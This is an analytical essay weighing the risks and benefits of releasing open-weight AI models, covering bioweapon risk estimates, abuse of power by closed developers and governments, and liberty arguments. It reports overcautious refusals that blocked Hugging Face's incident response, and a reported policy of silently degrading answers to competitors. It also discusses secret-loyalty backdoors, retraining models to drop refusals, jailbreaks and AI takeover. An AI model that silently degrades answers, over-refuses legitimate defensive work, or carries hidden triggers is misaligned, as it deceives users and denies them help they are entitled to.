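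Righetti considered a future in which AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack would then rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. Very few of them would want to, and he puts each person's chance of attempting an attack in a given year well below one in a million, even for biologists with doctorates. He thinks about one attack in five would become an epidemic. If nobody takes further precautions, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

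In this calculation, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because the newly capable are, on average, less inclined to try than the specialists who could already do it. Righetti's 90% range for the riskier future is wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and its low end equals his central estimate for the present. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% for the present and 0.6% for the riskier future.

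The Active Site trial found no increase in how many novices completed the core tasks, but its results don't rule out that AI already helps novices as much as Righetti imagines. At the top of the confidence interval, models would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a little more than 10 points. The comparison is only rough, because the trial's participants were less qualified than Righetti's graduates and their tasks were not the same as making influenza.

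The number of people who would attempt bioterrorism is the hardest part to estimate, because it has been so rare. One reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a 2025 essay by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that terrorists mostly don't use the many cheap ways to do terrible damage without biology. This is a strong reason to expect few attempts, and Greenblatt accepts that it lowers the risk substantially. But he thinks a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support the low probabilities of catastrophe he has in mind. He also worries that one widely reported incident could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States.

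The limited evidence about intentions comes largely from closed services. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, and blocked them. The cases show that some of the users to watch are trained scientists, but worrying research is not an attack, and the cases don't show how many people want to carry one out. Anthropic could see these scientists only because they were using its service, and nobody would have seen them using a downloaded model.

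### What open weights add to the total

The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments in a written test. The generalists gave similar answers.

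Most of the participants did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This doesn't establish that the risk is 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also have many other abilities, as a model from the 2030s probably would. If so, a model that passed years early is weaker evidence of danger than they supposed. But they also underestimated how fast models would improve, which should make everyone more worried.

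In the survey's scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two precautions in place. One would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The other would require frontier models to be closed and add safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

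The institute's summary gives no separate figure for closed weights. The survey combined them with jailbreaking safeguards, which made sense because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but this makes the survey much less useful for the dispute over open weights. The combined precaution and screening together lowered the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is roughly the most that closing the weights could have contributed. If screening accounted for nearly all of that reduction, closing the weights contributed almost nothing. An open-source proponent would naturally prefer screening, because it leaves everyone free to download models.

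Greenblatt tries to isolate the effect of open weights by comparing a world where anyone can download models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with one where such models exist only behind good safeguards. He thinks the open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year and kill perhaps 100,000 people a year in expectation. He puts COVID's toll at about 30 million, so an added chance of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest must come from the "somewhat more" and from the possibility of much worse pandemics. He calls his estimate quite uncertain. For comparison, Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, counting help from both open and closed models but only attacks by lone wolves.

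Greenblatt's comparison also assumes that closed models have good safeguards, and in mid-2025 they often did not. Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards. If Anthropic improved its safeguards, the total risk would therefore fall, but releasing the weights of a similar model would add more risk than before.

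The two sides disagree mainly about the last step in the argument, which is how much of the dangerous help an attacker could get elsewhere. Amodei and Nvidia could agree on every laboratory result and still disagree about this. No trials have tested it, so the estimates are guesses. If models become much more helpful to novices than they were in 2025, the published figures are consistent with open release adding anywhere from close to zero to a little under one percentage point of catastrophic risk a year.

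Open-source advocates can fairly cite the Active Site trial as evidence that mid-2025 models had not turned novices into virologists, but the trial doesn't show what late-2026 models can do or how much models help people with some training. Safety advocates can fairly cite forecasters who assume very capable models and estimate an annual risk of about 0.6% to 1.5%, which is high for something that could kill millions of people. But those figures include the risk from closed models, so they don't measure the risk from open weights alone.

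### Whether holding back works when rivals are months behind

Withholding a dangerous model may achieve little if others soon release a comparable one. *Beyond the Binary* described open models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones in 2025, and a year later Kimi K3 ranked close behind the best American models. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's.

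To take an invented example, suppose an American company withholds a model that would have added 0.6 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic. Six months later, a Chinese company releases the weights of an equally capable model. The delay has avoided about 0.3 percentage points of risk, which would save 7,500 lives in expectation at Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. That is a large one-time benefit, but after the Chinese release the annual risk is the same as if the American company had released its model.

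The delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. For example, six months could be enough time for a government to require screening of DNA orders if it were already prepared to do so, but not enough to build much vaccine capacity. The delay also provides some warning, since testers can study a closed model and learn roughly what open ones will be able to do a few months later.

Open-source proponents therefore have a strong case that restraint by one company or country can't keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for long. This argument is weaker against a rule that binds everyone. Amodei says the testing he proposes would have to be global to be effective, and would need the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

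Amodei also thinks the lag could be lengthened. He wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end chip smuggling, and crack down on large-scale distillation. If these measures worked, Chinese developers would fall further behind, and would take longer to match a model that an American company withheld. Someone could doubt this forecast about export controls whatever they believe about the risk from viruses.

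A short lag also causes a problem for anyone who judges releases by their marginal risk. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3, a model people could already download, was a sensible way for Reflection to find out what Beam adds. But if each later developer compares its model only with the previous release, every release might look harmless even if open models as a whole were becoming far more dangerous. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

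### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Amodei thinks the July letter's claim that wide access favours defenders is at least as likely to be wrong as right, and he points to biology. He worries that a capable model may let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into production.

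Amodei has the better argument on biology, where the signatories' claim is hard to apply. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. An attacker who releases a contagious virus doesn't have to distribute it. But Amodei's argument depends on his forecast that models will make the attack quick, and the laboratory evidence from 2025 did not show that they had.

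The letter's claim is more plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often send everyone the fix over the internet. But the order in which people get access may still matter more than how many get it. A company can give selected organisations early access to a new model so that they can fix their systems before attackers have anything similar. According to an account of his essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the open-model developer Nathan Lambert says that how much such private access can achieve still needs research. He accepts that the cybersecurity dangers may eventually be too great for an open release, but argues that relying on a single private company to secure essential international infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium".

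How much risk open release adds depends heavily on how many defenders there are and whether anyone can identify them. Nearly every hospital, bank and town council runs software that needs defending, and no company could vet them all. Far fewer organisations make vaccines or screen DNA orders, so a closed developer could give them special access and keep the model from everyone else. But somebody would have to decide who deserves access, and the developer could still withdraw it. When Anthropic shut down its best models in June 2026, defenders who relied on them lost access along with everyone else, while people who had downloaded an open model could keep using it.

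The testing Amodei proposes can answer only half the question of whether attackers or defenders gain more. It can show how much a model helps someone trying to do harm, but not how fast a country can manufacture a vaccine or how many hospitals will install a security patch.

Despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, Greenblatt thinks that releasing such models is probably better than withholding them. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits would justify the deaths. But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he expects open weights to reduce it somewhat, by helping defenders outside the big companies who study how to keep AI under control and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He still won't campaign for the releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

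One of Greenblatt's readers objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide most of the benefit to safety research by releasing only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt replied that this was quite uncertain, and predicted that researchers would increasingly use somewhat bigger models.

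He expects open weights to become a bad idea once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He would also see much less benefit in open weights if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. None of these conditions depends on what a novice can do in a laboratory, so another trial like Active Site's could double his estimate of the deaths and still affect his verdict less than a test of whether open models can do AI research.

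## How likely the controllers of closed models are to abuse their power

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and for what, and a government can overrule the developer. Many open-source proponents expect developers and governments to abuse this power. That expectation is a forecast, but some proponents would object to unchecked power even if nobody abused it, which is a matter of values.

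In the formula for a release decision, Δq is how much release lowers the probability of abuse. It depends on how likely abuse is if models stay closed and how much of it open weights would prevent. Proponents of release usually focus on the danger of abuse and assume that open weights would prevent it. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto arguing that the biggest risk from AI is one government or other entity having too much power over it, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But abuse can mean anything from raising prices to overthrowing a government, and open weights would prevent some kinds much better than others.

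### Exploiting customers who can't easily leave

A hospital that builds its records system around one company's model has to rebuild and retest it before switching to another. The company can exploit this by raising prices or imposing worse terms. The signatories of the July letter, which Microsoft published, also worry that customers could lose the knowledge and capabilities they have built up with a provider, but they give no examples.

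*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, raises a better-documented worry. It describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The policy was close to abuse because it protected the company from rivals and the user would not have known about it. The reversal suggests that criticism restrains companies, though people can only criticize a policy they have heard of.

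Anthropic also required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It said it needed the data to study jailbreaks, and admitted that the change had real drawbacks. That looks more like an ordinary, unwelcome change in terms, and customers who disliked it could use another model.

How often companies get away with abusing their power depends on competition. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that five major American companies were "vigorously competing" on frontier models, though he added that this could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

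Open weights are a good remedy for this kind of abuse. Several companies sell access to Kimi K3, so a customer unhappy with one can move to another without changing models. Even customers who never use an open model may pay less because open models exist. But most of this belongs in B, the ordinary benefit of release. Overcharging a hospital does real harm, but the harm isn't comparable to a pandemic.

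### Deciding what people may ask

A rule built into a popular model applies to everyone who uses it. A company could use such rules to steer what people learn about an election or about the company itself. Users would struggle to notice because each sees only their own conversations. The best evidence from 2026 concerns a milder problem, safety rules that block legitimate work.

Anthropic knowingly set Fable's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. The refusals are irritating, but disclosing them is honest and lets users look elsewhere.

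In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its engineers first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack using leading models from commercial services. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because they could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen credentials in the records outside the company's systems.

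Hugging Face later said the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased.

Proponents can fairly cite this as a case where closed models failed a defender when it needed help and an open model worked. But it isn't evidence of abuse, because nobody at Anthropic decided to leave Hugging Face defenceless. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This is also a single case, from a company whose business depends on people sharing models.

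A closed developer could meet the same need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. Anthropic does this with Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards. Mythos helps only defenders whom Anthropic approves before they are attacked. Open weights remove this limit completely because anyone can use them without approval, including attackers.

### Cutting off a model

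The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos is the clearest case of a government using its power over a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came three days after the models' release and barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials cited national security in their letter but gave no details. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

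Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what had alarmed them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all eight could write the same code. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

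The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Officials also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, DW reported.

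The US government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, without first publishing its evidence. It is much less clear whether it abused that power. Officials had a specific safety concern, even if they exaggerated it, and they reversed the order within three weeks. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof of a motive. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

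Foreign governments have reason to worry even if the motive was innocent. In August, the British government was assessing how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security, partly because of the June order. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, attributes this to a Financial Times report.

Open weights offer their best protection here, because a British company that had downloaded a model would have kept it whatever Washington ordered. But the protection begins only once the weights are released. A government that knows it can't recall a model has more reason to block its release, so more open weights might mean fewer shutdowns of models already in use but more bans on releasing new ones.

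### Commandeering a model

A government may also want to use a model for something its developer forbids. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why the word "lawful" did not reassure him. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at a scale lawmakers never had in mind. His main objection on weapons was that current models are too unreliable. He said officials had threatened to drop Anthropic,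 to label it a "supply chain risk", and to force it to remove its restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

The Pentagon applied the designation to Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California blocked one version of the designation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version, made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

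The government's lawyers instead present Anthropic as the controller that can't be trusted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth concluded that the company might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. DW reported that the Pentagon also denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

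Each party therefore fears that the other will abuse its control over a closed model. The case establishes that the government was willing to make refusal expensive. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The case doesn't establish that the Pentagon used Claude to spy on anyone or that Anthropic sabotaged anything.

Open weights would have solved the Pentagon's problem, because it could have run a downloaded model on its own computers with no supplier to object or interfere. That would have been worse for an American who fears surveillance, because nobody could have said no to the Pentagon. The dispute is therefore a poor argument for open weights if the government is the gatekeeper one distrusts.

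A developer's refusal is weak protection. Google, OpenAI and xAI already had military contracts when Anthropic refused, according to Fortune (2026), so the Pentagon could turn to them. Two civil liberties groups, the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union, nevertheless filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Seizing power with AI

Anyone trying to take over a country illegally has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them could refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need for human cooperation. Amodei touched on this danger in his statement to the Pentagon, writing that autonomous weapons without proper oversight can't match the judgment of professional troops.

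Nobody has seized a country this way, and none of the 2026 cases comes close. The worry is about what future models will be able to do. It still matters a great deal to the argument over open weights, because a lasting dictatorship is the only kind of abuse that could plausibly be as bad as a catastrophic pandemic.

Whether open weights would help stop a seizure of power depends on how the plotters attempt it. If a company's leaders had sole use of a model far better than any other at hacking and military planning, releasing its weights would give their opponents the same abilities. But if a president had replaced much of the army with machines that obeyed only him, he would still control them even if his opponents all had copies of the model.

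A developer might also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the developer gave a signal. Outside researchers could look for this in released weights, but not in a closed model's. They might well miss it, though, because hidden behaviour is hard to find, and a government could be running a different version from the one they examined.

Open weights could even make coups easier. If a general in a country with no AI industry asks a closed model to help plan a coup, the model may refuse or the provider may suspend his account. If he downloads an open model, he can train it to stop refusing, and nobody will see what he asks. For this kind of abuse, Δq might be negative.

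People who fear that AI systems will seize power also have reason to fear a coup led by humans. A leader who gives AI control of his army has to trust it completely, and after the coup few people would be able to stop the systems if they had aims of their own. A safety advocate can therefore think concentrated power is as dangerous as any open-source proponent does, and still prefer closed models with better checks on the people who run them. For example, outside auditors could test models for secret loyalties. Companies could require several people to approve any change to a model's rules and train models to refuse to help anyone seize power.

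If such checks worked, open weights would have less abuse to prevent. One objection is that the companies and governments under suspicion would be running the checks. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and weapons were a small check of this kind, and the Pentagon responded by replacing Anthropic as the supplier.

### Too powerful to distribute, or to centralize

In August 2026, Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm had signed the July letter, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied on X with a long defence of his views on regulation. Sacks wrote in response that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

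Sacks describes the disagreement well in one respect, because both halves of his slogan assume that AI will be enormously powerful. The argument is therefore no longer about whether powerful AI is hype. In terms of the formula, Sacks expects more harm from Δq·A and Amodei expects more from Δp·L.

But "too powerful" means something different in each half of the slogan. AI is too powerful to centralize if it gives its owner a large advantage over everyone else. Distributing it shrinks that advantage, because a would-be dictator gains little from a model that all his opponents have. AI is too powerful to distribute if it lets one person do terrible harm, such as spreading a virus, which requires no advantage over others. More capable models could make both halves true at once. Someone who believed both would see danger in open and closed models alike, and might reasonably want to slow down development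 itself.

The slogan is also unfair to Amodei, who does not want to forbid distribution. Kahn reports that Amodei wrote that he favours rules that address the particular dangers of open-weight models without excluding them. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

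Sacks thinks rules of this kind would centralize AI anyway. He predicts that a federal agency for AI, which he compares to the department that issues driving licences, would make developers wait for approval of their models and hold America back against China. He has long argued that only companies like Anthropic could easily comply. People could test this forecast by counting how many companies still train frontier models once such rules apply. Exemptions for small firms would weaken his argument, but they would not help an open-weight developer whose model was good enough to count as frontier.

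Sacks warns mainly about companies, but the strongest exercises of central control over AI in 2026 came from the administration he has advised, which switched off Fable and tried to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Anyone who accepts his principle should worry about officials at least as much as about Amodei.

### Whether open models still leave power with those who own the chips

In the same exchange, Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, which he attributed to the computing power needed to train and serve the best models. He argued that open models only partly solve this, because people need computing power to train and run them too.

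He is right about training. Konwinski, who is on the other side of the debate, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Anyone who relies on open weights therefore relies on a few rich companies continuing to give them away. Users can keep the models they have already downloaded, but an old model may be a poor defence against somebody with a new one.

Running a model is much cheaper, so the objection is weaker here. Hugging Face needed only enough computers to run one investigation. A reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller firms would need a server with eight of Nvidia's expensive chips, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough. People without suitable computers can rent them, usually from a choice of several companies. They still depend on those companies, but a cloud company that rents out computers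 has less control over what people ask than a company that owns the only copy of the model.

The objection is much stronger for a seizure of power than for a price rise or a refusal, which a user can escape by running a single copy of an open model. Suppose a company can run a million copies of its best model, while its opponents have the same weights but can afford to run only a thousand. Each copy is equally capable, but the company has a thousand times as many. If AI systems do most of the research, hacking and planning, that difference could decide who wins.

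Konwinski more or less accepts this. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons in which academics and others outside the big companies would share frontier-scale computing power and the best models. The July signatories also ask for public spending on computing. If computing power is the bottleneck, such spending might do more to limit concentration than any single release, without requiring anyone to publish the weights of a dangerous model. But it would give a good deal of power to whoever allocates the computers.

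### How the forecasts compare with those for biology

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of Δq, the amount by which releasing a capable model would change the chance that its controllers abuse their power. Forecasts of biological risk do exist, though they are uncertain and have gaps. They are also supported by laboratory trials, while the case for expecting abuse consists of examples and arguments.

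Part of the reason is that researchers can't run an experiment to see what presidents would do with an obedient army. The many past coups offer some guidance, but most took place in countries with weak institutions and none relied on AI. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the June order is the first known American use of export controls of its kind. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such orders will come or how many will be malicious.

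Future abuse of frontier AI is also hard to forecast because it may depend on a few dozen executives and officials. Averages are little help with so few people, and an election or a boardroom quarrel could replace the ones who matter. A forecaster of bioterrorism, by contrast, can multiply the tiny chance that any one person attempts an attack by the hundreds of thousands of people who might be able to.

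A rough calculation still helps show where people disagree. Suppose two people both think there is a 2% chance that somebody uses closed AI to seize power. One thinks open weights would prevent a tenth of these seizures, because computing power and control of the army would decide the rest. The other thinks they would prevent half. The first person's Δq is 0.2 percentage points and the second's is 1 point, the same figures that the safety advocate and the open-source proponent held in the earlier worked example. Their estimates differ fivefold even though they trust the people in charge equally.

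Whether open weights would help is also the easier of the two questions to study, at least for lesser abuses. Researchers could ask Fable's customers how many switched to an open-weight model during the June shutdown, how many used another closed model, and how many had no adequate alternative.

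## Liberty and openness as values in themselves

A person could want open weights even if he expected those who control closed models never to abuse their power. He might think that people are entitled to tools nobody else controls, just as they are entitled to vote whether or not their votes improve the government. This support for openness is intrinsic. Someone whose support is instrumental wants openness for what it brings, such as safety, competition or prosperity, and would give it up if something else brought more.

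The July 2026 letter's arguments for openness were almost entirely instrumental. The clearest source of support for openness as a value in itself is an older argument among programmers. The GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* explains that the terms "open source" and "free software" describe almost the same programs but stand for different values. Most supporters of open source argue that sharing code makes software more powerful and reliable, while the free software movement treats sharing as "an ethical imperative" that follows from respect for users' freedom.

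### Stallman's case for free software

Richard Stallman, the programmer who began the free software movement in 1983, argues in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that whoever controls a program has power over its users. He calls this power "unjust in itself" and separately argues that it tempts developers to mistreat users. By April 2023 the movement had listed around 600 examples of such mistreatment, but his objection to the power itself doesn't depend on them. When people ask him about the advantages of free software, he objects that the word "advantages" is too weak for a matter of freedom.

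A program is free in Stallman's sense if users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, copy it, and share their changed versions. He considers using a program on someone else's server no better than using a secret one, because the operator then controls the user's computing. By this standard, Anthropic wrongs its customers by offering Fable only as a service, however well it treats them. Kimi K3 comes closer but falls short because Moonshot sets conditions for large businesses. Stallman also requires source code, the form of a program that people can read. Weights are more like the lists of numbers that a computer executes. People can change them by further training, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads code.

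None of this means that Anthropic ought to release Fable. Stallman holds that developers who keep a program entirely to themselves mistreat nobody, although they miss a chance to do good. Anthropic could satisfy him either by releasing the weights or by offering the model to no one. Keeping its best model for its own use would be worse for anyone who fears concentrated power, because the company would have a larger advantage over everyone else than if it sold access. Stallman's principle protects a program's users, but much of the worry about AI concerns people who may never use it.

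Stallman also makes an exception for harmful programs. His earlier essay, *Why Software Should Be Free*, weighs the costs and benefits of software ownership to society, counting freedom along with material goods. One of his examples is a laser printer that Xerox gave to a laboratory at MIT. Xerox kept the code secret, so the programmers there couldn't make it warn people about paper jams, as their old printer did, and it often stood idle for an hour. The essay assumes that having a program available is good, but Stallman accepts in a footnote that this is not always so. He cites a database of personal information that was so unpopular that its maker withdrew it, and writes that most of his argument does not apply to such a case. He adds that ownership is a poor remedy, because an owner will still supply the program to somebody.

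A forecast that developers will behave well would therefore not change Stallman's view, but his argument might not cover a model that is forecast to be destructive. Short of that, he opposes licence conditions on how people use software. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he compares them to selling pens with rules about what the buyer may write. The criminal law still applies to what people do with the pen. He does let developers choose which features to build, so a company could leave virology out of a model's training without breaking his rules.

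### Howard's Enlightenment and Alexander's yeomen

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposed proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He argued that a service a company has made safe gives the public only limited access to the full model, so the few people with full access would have far more power than everyone else. He compared wide access to AI with the Enlightenment. Most earlier societies had kept education and power for an elite, before some took the risk of trusting everyone with schooling and the vote. He wanted people to ask what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI.

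Howard supports this principle partly with predictions. He expects most people to use models to create and protect. He expects licensing to fail, because thieves can copy weights and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train models. He also writes that "we have time", citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast looks much weaker now than it did in 2023. His comparison with the Enlightenment also relies partly on evidence, since he says its results refuted the people who thought humanity too wicked to be free. However, the comparison doesn't cover someone who releases a virus, whom others can't outvote as they could a malicious voter.

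If AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, Howard thinks licences would be unnecessary and might let big companies capture their regulator, but he roughly concludes that we could live with that. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks licensing could lead to the destruction of society. His objection grows with the power he expects AI to have. Someone who thought licensing violated a basic right would find it harder to accept in either case. This suggests that Howard's case is largely instrumental, and that he would have reason to soften it if he came to believe that licences would concentrate little power.

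It is harder to tell what he would say if open models turned out to be extremely dangerous. He would rather secure laboratories and DNA printers than restrict models, and argues that this is a smaller and less invasive job than controlling the world's computers. But this does not show what he would support if securing the laboratories were not enough.

Scott Alexander's contrast between free yeomen and corporate serfs is about ownership. In Astral Codex Ten, he writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, because a company that sells access lets people use its model only temporarily and under the company's guidelines. He values independence and treats open weights as one route to it, since he thinks people could also become free yeomen in other ways, though these are "fewer and harder".

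He has already changed his view of the danger in response to the facts. In 2016 he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because he assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with an open model could then develop frontier models themselves. He is less worried now because training takes so much computing power that people can use an open model without being able to improve on it. If they could improve on it, his old objection would apply again.

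### A gatekeeper who never says no

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not the other uses it. Under this definition, a serf with a kind lord is still unfree. Pettit compares his theory with two rival theories, and a customer who uses Fable only to write poems illustrates the difference.

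For Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only when something prevents him from doing what he wants. A customer who only wants poems from Fable is free by this definition, because Fable writes them. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He thought freedom required every option to be open, including the ones a person doesn't want. By that standard the customer is slightly less free, because Fable would block many cybersecurity requests if he made them. Pettit adds that no one else may have the power to close those options at will. The customer can write with Fable only as long as Anthropic and the American government allow it, as he would have discovered in June 2026.

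Pettit traces the idea to the Roman republic, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. His modern examples are a wife whose husband has legal powers over her that he never uses, and a worker whose employer can dismiss her at will. Abuse may be very unlikely in both cases, but that does not remove the objection, because the wife and the worker can do as they like only while the husband and the employer remain well disposed toward them.

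Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is just an obscure name for being confident that nobody will interfere. If they are right, a complaint about domination is a forecast about interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual reply, which is that someone with an exceptionally kind master could have this confidence and still be dominated.

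Suppose two companies each have a one in a thousand chance of ever abusing their control of a model, and would do equal harm if they did. The founder's good character restrains the first company, and courts restrain the second. A person who cares only about results should be indifferent between them. If someone still prefers the second company, they value non-domination for itself. The odds have to cover the whole future, because otherwise the preference might only reflect a worry about the founder's successor.

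Pettit claims only that dependence on a gatekeeper makes people less free, which leaves open whether the arrangement is wrong on balance. The encyclopedia gives the example of parents, whose power over their children the law can reduce but perhaps not remove without destroying family life. In the formula for a release decision, non-domination would be part of V, the value of openness apart from its results, and a large enough danger could outweigh it.

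### Whether independence requires open weights

Republicans, in this philosophical sense, try to weaken the master's control over other people rather than improve his character. They do this by limiting his power or by making people less dependent on him. Open weights reduce dependence, but only for models that people have already downloaded.

Competition could also reduce dependence, since customers who dislike one company's rules can go to another. Competition would not help if every company refused the same request, or if one government could order them all to stop. Stallman would reject this solution anyway, because customers would only be choosing who controls their computing. Pettit's theory is easier to satisfy because it concerns the power to interfere at will, and a company has less of that power when its customers can easily leave.

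Rights of appeal would limit the gatekeeper's power directly. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he answers to her for what he does with the keys. An AI company would be more like Bob if its users had a say in its rules, it had to explain its refusals, and an independent body could overrule it. Anthropic tells users when Fable has blocked a request, but that falls short of this. Appeals also take time. Hugging Face needed help while investigating a break-in, so a ruling a month later would have been useless.

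A government could set the rules for everyone, but it might then become the gatekeeper. Howard warns that a licensing board could be the most powerful group in the world. Pettit thinks citizens escape domination by the state only if they share control of it equally, through elections, courts, a free press and public reasons for decisions. A decision passes his "tough-luck test" if the people who lose can regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. The order against Fable would struggle to pass this test because officials explained so little. The problem is worse for foreigners. A British company has no vote in American elections, so reforming the American government would help it less than a downloaded model would.

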